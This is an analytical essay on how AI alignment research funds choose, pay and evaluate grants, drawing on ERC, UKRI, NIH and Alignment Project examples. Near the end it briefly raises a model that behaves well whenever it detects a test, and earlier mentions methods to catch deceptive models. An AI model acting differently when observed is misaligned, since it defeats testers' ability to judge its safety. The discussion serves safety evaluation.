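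The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 starting grants, 60 percent more than the year before (The Brussels Times, *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*, 2026). It expects to fund 373 of them (Daily Baltic, *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%*, 2026), or about 4.8 percent, down from 8.8 percent in the previous round (UKRO, *The ERC announces the winners of its 2026 Starting Grant competition*, 2026). A smaller budget alone would have lowered the success rate only to 7.8 percent, so the extra applications account for most of the fall. But the council had also opened the scheme to researchers up to ten years after their doctorate, so it is unclear how many of the extra applications were due to AI.

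AI also makes a well-written proposal weaker evidence of a good idea. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, competitions identify good ideas only because poor ones take more work to turn into convincing proposals. If a language model can make a weak idea look just as convincing as a good one, reviewers learn little from how well a team writes.

Some funders have responded with bans and limits. From September 2025, according to Ohio State University, the NIH, the American medical research funder, limited each lead researcher to six applications a year and refused to consider any that AI had substantially developed. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who wrote the Research on Research Institute's analysis, think such bans are impossible to enforce. The limit of six is enforceable but probably affects few people, since about 70 percent of applicants in Pollitt and colleagues' British survey had submitted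 seven or fewer proposals in three years.

A limit on applications from each university can reduce the total much further, but the university then has to hold its own contest to decide who may apply. Some of the British applicants said these contests added to their work. UKRI's *Demand management for funding applications* also allows limits after a call has opened, in exceptional circumstances, so a team might spend weeks on a proposal that it can no longer submit. A funder worried about getting too many applications should set the limit at the start, or use a very short first form.

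Funders can also use AI to judge proposals. In an early attempt, CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network supported by UKRI, used it to reject half of the proposals in one funding call. After academics protested, CRANE promised to reassess every application, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports.

Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, asked six language models to score 2,267 British applications and compared their scores with experts'. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the best model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's. Two human reviewers agreed only slightly better, at 0.24. Members of the final panels agreed with one another at 0.38, but with the model at only 0.14. The models were small and already old when Yusuf published,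 so the newest ones may do better. Yusuf suggests using models to help identify the weakest proposals or to replace one of several reviewers, but not to make the final choice.

UKRI is starting more cautiously, by comparing AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. It also plans to interview applicants for higher-risk awards. Interviews would suit an alignment fund, because a team that has relied on AI to write its proposal may struggle to explain what result would prove its idea wrong. Half-hour interviews with 101 shortlisted teams would take about 50 hours, which is manageable, while interviewing all 800 teams would take 400 hours.

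### Panels and programme managers

Because reviewers often disagree, funders have reason to consider who should choose the winners. Most public funders use *peer review*, in which other researchers score each proposal and a panel ranks them. The National Science Foundation awards 96 percent of its money after competitive review, according to *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding*. DARPA instead relies on programme managers, who usually stay for three to five years. Each manager designs a programme, chooses the teams with advice from experts, and can drop projects that aren't working. ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, gives its programme directors similar freedom.

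One person can decide faster than a panel that meets three times a year, but budgets, contracts and partner agencies can cause longer delays than reviewers do. The Alignment Project used a panel and announced its winners within seven months of opening, while DARPA's AI Forge still listed no awards sixteen months after the White House called for the programme.

A manager can take risks more easily than a panel can. Suppose three reviewers each give a conventional proposal 7 out of 10, and give a strange one 10, 8 and 2. A panel that adds up the scores will choose the conventional proposal by 21 points to 20. A manager can ask why one reviewer gave the strange proposal a 10, and fund it if the answer is convincing. This matters in alignment because experts disagree about which approaches could work at all.

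Teams also need to believe that an early failure won't end their funding. *Science, Interrupted* (Tham, 2020) summarises a study of biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that gives scientists more freedom and, in effect, longer grants than the National Institutes of Health does. These biologists were more likely to produce influential papers and explore new directions. A manager who backs a strange idea but expects results in six months will lose much of this benefit.

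Favouritism is the main danger of giving one person so much power. Alignment researchers are a small group, and a manager recruited from among them will know many of the applicants. Gross and Bergstrom support letting officials seek out promising researchers, but warn that this can help people who are already successful and shut out newcomers. Panel members have favourites too, but it is harder for one member to impose them. Outsiders also find it harder to check ARIA's choices because the British government exempted the agency from the Freedom of Information Act.

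A funder can combine the two methods by having a panel choose most of the winners and letting a manager spend perhaps a fifth of the budget on shortlisted projects that divided the reviewers. The manager should publish a short reason for each choice, declare any ties to the applicants, and leave the decision to someone else when those ties are close. UKRI has begun to give its programme directors more choice over how to assess applications, which would allow this kind of arrangement.

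### Paying in stages

After choosing the winners, a funder can limit its losses by paying in stages. In June 2026, UKRI launched two university laboratories to develop new kinds of AI, one led by University College London and the other by Oxford. They will share up to £60 million, but each receives only about £8 million at first. UKRI planned to assess their early progress and plans in the autumn before confirming the rest.

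Suppose a funder supports ten projects that cost £1 million each. If it first pays each project £250,000, then reviews them all and funds only the best six to completion, it spends £7 million instead of £10 million. But teams know they might be among the four that lose their funding. If losing it would cost a team £200,000 in missed job offers and moving expenses, each team will want about £80,000 more to accept the risk. That reduces the saving from £3 million to £2.2 million. And if the review comes too early to show which projects are failing, the funder saves money only by funding less research.

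UKRI's review came within months of the launch, so it could judge plans and recruitment but hardly any research. Each laboratory has to set aside £2 million for at least ten doctoral students, who are the most vulnerable if funding stops. The initial £8 million could cover them even if the rest of the funding never arrived.

The Alignment Project uses much shorter stages. It pays monthly in arrears, only after the team has done the work and reported on its milestones. An average project lasting a year costs about £37,500 a month, so a team that waits a month for each payment needs £75,000 of its own to keep going. A university can easily cover that, but a new non-profit may not. AISI will consider making one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

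The deadline for starting work can cause trouble too. At a public briefing in August 2025, one applicant pointed out that two weeks was not long enough to recruit researchers, so any delay in hiring would use up project time. A funder could avoid this by counting project time from when the main researcher arrives.

Milestones can also distort the research. Suppose meeting a milestone is worth £100,000 to the team. An easy milestone produces a result of value 1 and has a 95 percent chance of success, while an ambitious one produces a result of value 5 and has a 40 percent chance. The ambitious milestone is worth about twice as much to the public on average, but the team will propose the easy one because it expects £95,000 from it and only £40,000 from the other.

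A team could also delay reporting a finished result until it needs one, split one paper into two, or promise to improve its score on a test it already knows it can pass. The funder can reduce these problems by paying for a properly conducted experiment whether or not the idea works. It should also let a team change its milestones when early results make them pointless, with the approval of someone who understands the research but didn't help design the project.

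The project ends with a final report, which the Alignment Project checks against the agreed outcomes. The team keeps any intellectual property, and the funders get a free licence to use it. If a team can't finish and doesn't have a good reason, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. The agreement should state clearly that finding out an idea was wrong counts as a good reason.

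### When the funder changes its plans

Applicants have much less protection when the funder changes its plans. In February 2026 both the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the British government announced that the Alignment Project's second round would open that summer. By August AISI had posted a notice on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason.

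AISI had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds. Some of the roughly 740 unsuccessful teams may have done so, and others may have turned down work to keep the summer free. If 200 teams each spent £5,000 on preparing, they lost £1 million in total. The next time AISI announces a date, good teams may wait for the application form before they start planning, and then submit weaker proposals.

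Cancelling a grant after a team has accepted it does far more harm. Suppose there is a chance d that the funder cancels before paying anything, after the team has given up its alternative, and that this costs the team K. The required reward becomes

R > O − M + (c/p + dK)/(1 − d)

With two stages, c/p was about £57,000. If K is £500,000 and the team sees a 10 percent chance of cancellation, the required reward rises by about £62,000. At 30 percent it rises by £239,000, more than the saving from using two stages.

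American researchers have good reason to worry that a grant will be cancelled early. In 2025 the Trump administration ended thousands of research grants before they were due to finish. The Bethesda Declaration, an open letter of protest by NIH employees that June, counted 2,100 terminated NIH grants worth about $9.5 billion. Courts restored some of them, but in August the Supreme Court let the agency proceed with about $783 million in cuts while the case continued. Many of the grants concerned subjects the new administration disliked, such as diversity and gender. An AI safety programme could be cut in the same way if a later government saw safety as an obstacle to economic growth.

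Even a delay in funding can damage a laboratory. Tham studied NIH grants that were renewed more than 30 days after they expired. In the two years around the expiry date, laboratories with one main grant spent 26 percent less per month on average than similar laboratories without a gap, and 94 percent less at the lowest point. They began cutting spending before the old grant expired and recovered about nine months after it did. Laboratories with several main grants kept their spending stable.

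A later study by Tham and three colleagues followed the staff through tax records. The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* reports that people in laboratories with a single grant became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States after a funding gap, an increase of almost 40 percent. The effect was about twice as large for students and junior researchers. Average earnings fell by 20 percent, so those who left weren't simply moving to better-paid jobs in industry. Some of those who disappeared from the records may have found work abroad.

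The NIH doesn't delay renewals at random and may process the best projects first, so part of the difference could arise because the delayed laboratories were already weaker. But every grant in these studies was eventually renewed, and cancelling grants would probably do more damage, especially to an independent safety team that depends on a single funder.

The Good Science Project suggests that the NIH could lend such laboratories money for up to six months and deduct the loan from the renewed grant. An alignment fund could do the same fairly cheaply. Supporting six average projects for six months would cost £1.35 million, or 5 percent of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the fund would recover much of that from the projects it renewed.

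A funder should also set the money aside before announcing a round, or make it clear that the date is only a hope. Grant agreements can promise a fixed payment if the funder cancels for reasons unrelated to the team's work. In the example with a 10 percent chance of cancellation, a promise of £250,000 would cost the funder £25,000 per team on average, and teams would accept a reward about £28,000 smaller. The funder pays the reward only in the 90 percent of cases where it doesn't cancel, so the smaller reward would save it about £25,000 on average. The promise therefore has no net cost on average, and it gives officials a reason to hesitate before cancelling.

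## Measuring whether the money changed anything

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, ran one of the first grant competitions for AI safety research. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops. These numbers measure the winners' output, but good researchers write papers whoever funds them. A funder needs to know the programme's *additionality*, the part of the work that would not have happened without the funding.

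Suppose funded teams write six papers each and rejected teams write three. If the funded teams would have written five without the grant, the grant produced one paper per team. Comparing them with the rejected teams suggests three, because

6 − 3 = (6 − 5) + (5 − 3)

The first bracket is the effect of the grant, and the second is the lead that the better teams had anyway. Nobody can observe the five papers that the winners would have written without the grant, because they received it. An evaluator therefore has to find rejected teams so similar to the winners that the second bracket is close to zero.

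### Comparing teams on either side of the line

The rejected teams most similar to the winners are usually the ones that only just missed, so the Air Force study of open and conventional competitions compared firms on either side of the winning score. Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. Howell, one of the economists behind that study, had already used it for energy research in *Financing Innovation* (2017), which studied small firms that applied to the US Department of Energy for grants.

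Howell's later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), explains the design in detail. It used 5,021 ranked applications to 428 competitions, which averaged about 11 applicants and 1.7 awards each. Officials ranked the firms without knowing how many would win, and a separate office then decided the number of awards, so the officials couldn't deliberately place a favourite just above the cutoff.

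A first-stage grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's later patent count, weighted by citations from other patents, by about 250 percent. More than half the firms had no later patents, so this figure depends heavily on a minority of very inventive firms. Employment rose by 19 percent, payroll by 29 percent and revenue by 15 percent. An early version of the research, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), found that the chance of attracting venture capital rose from 10 to 19 percent.

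Second-stage grants of up to $1 million did much less. They doubled citation-weighted patents but had no clear effect on jobs, pay or revenue. There were too few applicants for a near-miss comparison, so Howell simply compared winners with losers, which should have made the grants look better than they were. Part of the problem was adverse selection. According to *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, almost 40 percent of first-stage winners didn't apply for the second stage, and firms with venture capital were especially likely not to apply.

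The first-stage grants seem to have worked because firms needed the cash, not because winning impressed investors. Santoleri and colleagues, in *The effects of R&D grants*, tested this directly in Europe, where some small firms received an official mark of quality but no money. Those firms did no better afterwards. A safety fund should therefore not assume that shortlisting a team helps it much.

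The method has two weaknesses. With only 11 applicants, the firms on either side of the line can differ a good deal, although in Howell's data a firm's rank did not predict its later results. The comparison also applies only to borderline applicants, so a funder can't use it to learn whether the team ranked first needed the money.

### Benefits that reach other people

A near-miss comparison can also leave out most of the benefit. If a funded team publishes a way to catch deceptive models and the rejected teams use it too, both groups improve and the gap between them shrinks. This is a serious problem for safety research, which governments fund largely so that other people will use it.

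In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues compared fields of research instead of applicants. Each institute within the US National Institutes of Health funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out. Azoulay and colleagues looked at applications within 25 places of the cutoff, where winning is close to luck. If ten of them concern cell signalling in cancer, about five should win. If seven win, the topic has received two more grants than expected, and an evaluator can check whether companies later patent more in related areas.

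An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents, or one for every two or three grants. More than half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. If public grants had only replaced company research, patents would not have increased. The margin of error runs from about zero to five patents, but a simpler comparison of the same fields over time gave a similar and much more precise estimate of 3.2.

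*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) also studies the Department of Energy's grants to small firms. Some American states add between 25 and 100 percent to a federal award, so a technology whose firms happen to be in those states gets extra money for reasons unrelated to its promise. The paper compares patenting across thousands of technology classes and finds that for every patent by a grant recipient, others produced three more.

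According to Myers's lecture slides, an extra $1 million produced 2.94 patents, of which recipients owned only 0.75. Counting only the recipients' patents would put the cost of each at $1.33 million, when the true cost was $340,000. Following citations from patent to patent would have missed about half of the benefit to others. These figures can't be compared directly with the health results, because Azoulay and colleagues divide the credit for each patent among all the fields it draws on.

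### When the money goes into pay

Other people can also lose from a grant. Most research spending goes on salaries, as Goolsbee (1998) points out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, so if few new scientists are available, more public money mainly raises the pay of existing ones. Goolsbee found that American government research spending raised scientists' wages, especially those of physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did a lot of defence work. According to *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, an article about the study, civil and mining engineers did little defence work and got no such rise. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore an unlikely explanation.

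Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves could be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would mean that 23 to 33 percent of the extra money went to higher pay rather than more research. Companies without government money also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

Near-miss comparisons don't reveal this, because pay rises for winners and losers alike. They can even make it look like success. Suppose two researchers want the only vacancy at a safety institute, and the researcher with a grant gets it. The comparison shows that the grant moved someone into the field, but without the grant the other researcher would have had the job.

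In a hypothetical £10 million AI safety programme, 40 percent of the money goes to higher pay for people already in the field. The other £6 million pays for new people, who cost £200,000 a year each.

| | Researchers added for a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| If all the money paid for new people | 50 | £200,000 |
| After £4 million goes to higher pay | 30 | £333,000 |
| After other safety groups lose ten people | 20 | £500,000 |

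The last row assumes that other safety groups have fixed budgets and employed 200 people at £190,000 each before the programme. When the programme raises the cost per person to £200,000, they can afford only 190 people. A funder that divided its budget by the cost of a researcher would report an effect two and a half times too large.

Higher pay isn't necessarily wasted, though. If it stops ten experienced people from leaving to make models more powerful, the programme has kept ten researchers who don't appear in the table. To find out whether this happened, the funder needs to know what people in the field earned before and after the programme, where leavers went and how many recruits were new to safety. Grant recipients can report some of this, but the funder would also have to survey groups it doesn't fund.

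Goolsbee's result depends on how quickly new people can enter a field. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, criticised the American government for funding more research without asking whether universities would train more scientists. Newer evidence suggests that universities do train somewhat more scientists when research funding rises. Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, studied energy technologies that received more money from Congress than the government's requests and party politics would predict. In their preliminary results, 10 percent more funding led to 2 to 4 percent more doctoral dissertations on the technology, at $3–6 million per extra dissertation. That money also paid for research, so not all of the cost was for training, but the results still suggest that funding alone is a slow and expensive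 way to enlarge a field.

### What AI safety funders have published

As of early December 2026, no government AI safety fund seems to have published an evaluation of what its grants changed. The nearest equivalent is Open Philanthropy's review of the 2015 competition, which it had helped fund with $1.186 million.

In its review, Open Philanthropy asked which of the 37 projects would have happened anyway. Nine seemed both promising and unlikely to have gone ahead without the competition, and four others seemed particularly likely to help the field grow. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work regardless. Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its own money had bought. About eight projects had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute, and six of those had gone fairly well after a year.

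This is a better test than counting papers, but it relies on judgement. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in its ratings, and one of the two people who made them had helped to run the competition. Open Philanthropy did not follow up the rejected applicants. It also became more worried about researchers describing their existing work as safety research, which would make a programme seem to have caused much more new safety research than it did.

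Programmes that train safety researchers have the same gap. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that none of the 17 programmes it examined had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants. Most score their applicants and reject the majority, so they already hold the data they need. MATS, one of the more open programmes, surveyed its former participants, and 30 percent said they would have taken part without a stipend, so they might have entered the field anyway.

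Someone from MATS replied that the programme aims mainly to get talented people into safety work sooner. That is a benefit if dangerous AI may be only a few years away, but an evaluator who checks only once could misjudge it. If a programme brings people in a year early, the people it accepted will be far ahead of those it narrowly rejected after one year, and the two groups will be level after three. The evaluator should measure at both times.

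### Using the Alignment Project's shortlist

About 41 of the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals did not win funding, and they form a natural comparison group because all 101 had passed the same first assessment. An evaluator would still need the final scores, since the weakest of the 41 may have been much worse than the winners.

The unfunded teams also received advice from the AI Security Institute's research sponsors, so the comparison would measure the effect of the grant but not of the advice. An evaluator could study the advice separately by comparing the lowest-ranked teams on the shortlist with those that just missed it. Some of the 41 may also have found other funders. If most did, a small gap would show that this grant was easy to replace, not that safety funding is useless.

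Three outcomes would show whether the programme is working:

- **People entering the field.** The evaluator could count team members with no earlier alignment papers who work on alignment two years after the decision. Public profiles and publications would show most of this.
- **Results that others adopt.** Useful signs include outside teams reproducing a finding or building on the code.
- **Methods used in released models.** Developers sometimes describe their safety methods when they release a model, but they may not mention all of them or credit the source.

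The biggest obstacle is the sample size. If a share s of projects would succeed without a grant, and there are n₁ funded and n₂ unfunded projects, the smallest effect that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

With 60 funded projects, 41 unfunded ones and a success rate of 50 percent, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect is 28 percentage points. If the grants raised the success rate by 15 points, the study would miss the effect about two times in three. Using only the 15 projects nearest the funding cutoff on each side makes the comparison fairer, but then the effect would have to be 51 points to be reliably detected. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 390 projects on each side.

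A second round is unlikely in 2026, so the sample won't grow soon. Several funders could pool their results, as the talent audit suggests, if they first agreed on which outcomes to measure. They would also need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use application scores for research. A consent box on the application form would cover future rounds.

The other obstacle is time. The first grants were announced in February 2026, so even one-year projects will finish in 2027 at the earliest, and developers would need longer to adopt the results. Medical research is even slower. Azoulay and colleagues found that only about 20 percent of the health grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 led within ten years to research that a patent cited. AI researchers publish faster, but a funder deciding its next budget in 2027 will rely mostly on the first outcome, people entering the field.

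The fund could learn sooner whether to expand. Money added after its launch paid for almost half of its projects. If the lowest-ranked winners do as well as the highest-ranked ones, the next £10 million would probably be well spent too. If they do much worse, the fund may already have run out of good proposals.

### Judging safety when disasters are rare

The public cares about a different outcome, which is fewer disasters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an AI disaster each year and a programme cuts it to 0.8 percent. That reduction could be worth an enormous amount, but it raises the chance of 20 years without a disaster only from 82 to 85 percent. If no disaster happened in that time, the funder would learn almost nothing about whether the programme worked, because it couldn't observe what would have happened without it.

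Funders therefore have to use intermediate measures, which can mislead. Judging research by patents, for example, would have made a loss of federal funding for American university researchers look like a success. According to NBER's summary, researchers who lost this funding became twice as likely to be named as an inventor on a patent, partly because they turned to companies that wanted to own the results, but they published less.

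Adoption by AI developers is a similarly flawed measure. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots more helpful, would score higher on it than almost any other safety technique, yet people in the field still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

A measure is harder to game when people outside the team produce it and the team can't prepare for the exact test. The table lists suggested replacements for some common measures.

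| Easy measure | How it can mislead | Harder measure to game |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | A team splits one result into three papers | Outside teams reproduce the result or use it in their own work |
| Number of researchers | People relabel their existing work as safety research | Newcomers still work on safety a year after the grant ends, as judged by readers who don't know who won |
| Adoption by developers | The method mainly makes the product more useful | Failures increase when testers switch the method off |
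| Number of reported incidents | A developer finds fewer problems by looking less | Outside testers count failures in a fixed number of new tasks |
| Resistance to attack | The team chooses weak attackers | Attackers who are paid for each success need more hours to break the system |

The last three measure the safety of a system directly, but they depend on developers giving testers access and cover only failures that someone has thought to test for. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could do well on all three, so a funder should give extra weight to research that finds ways to catch such a model.
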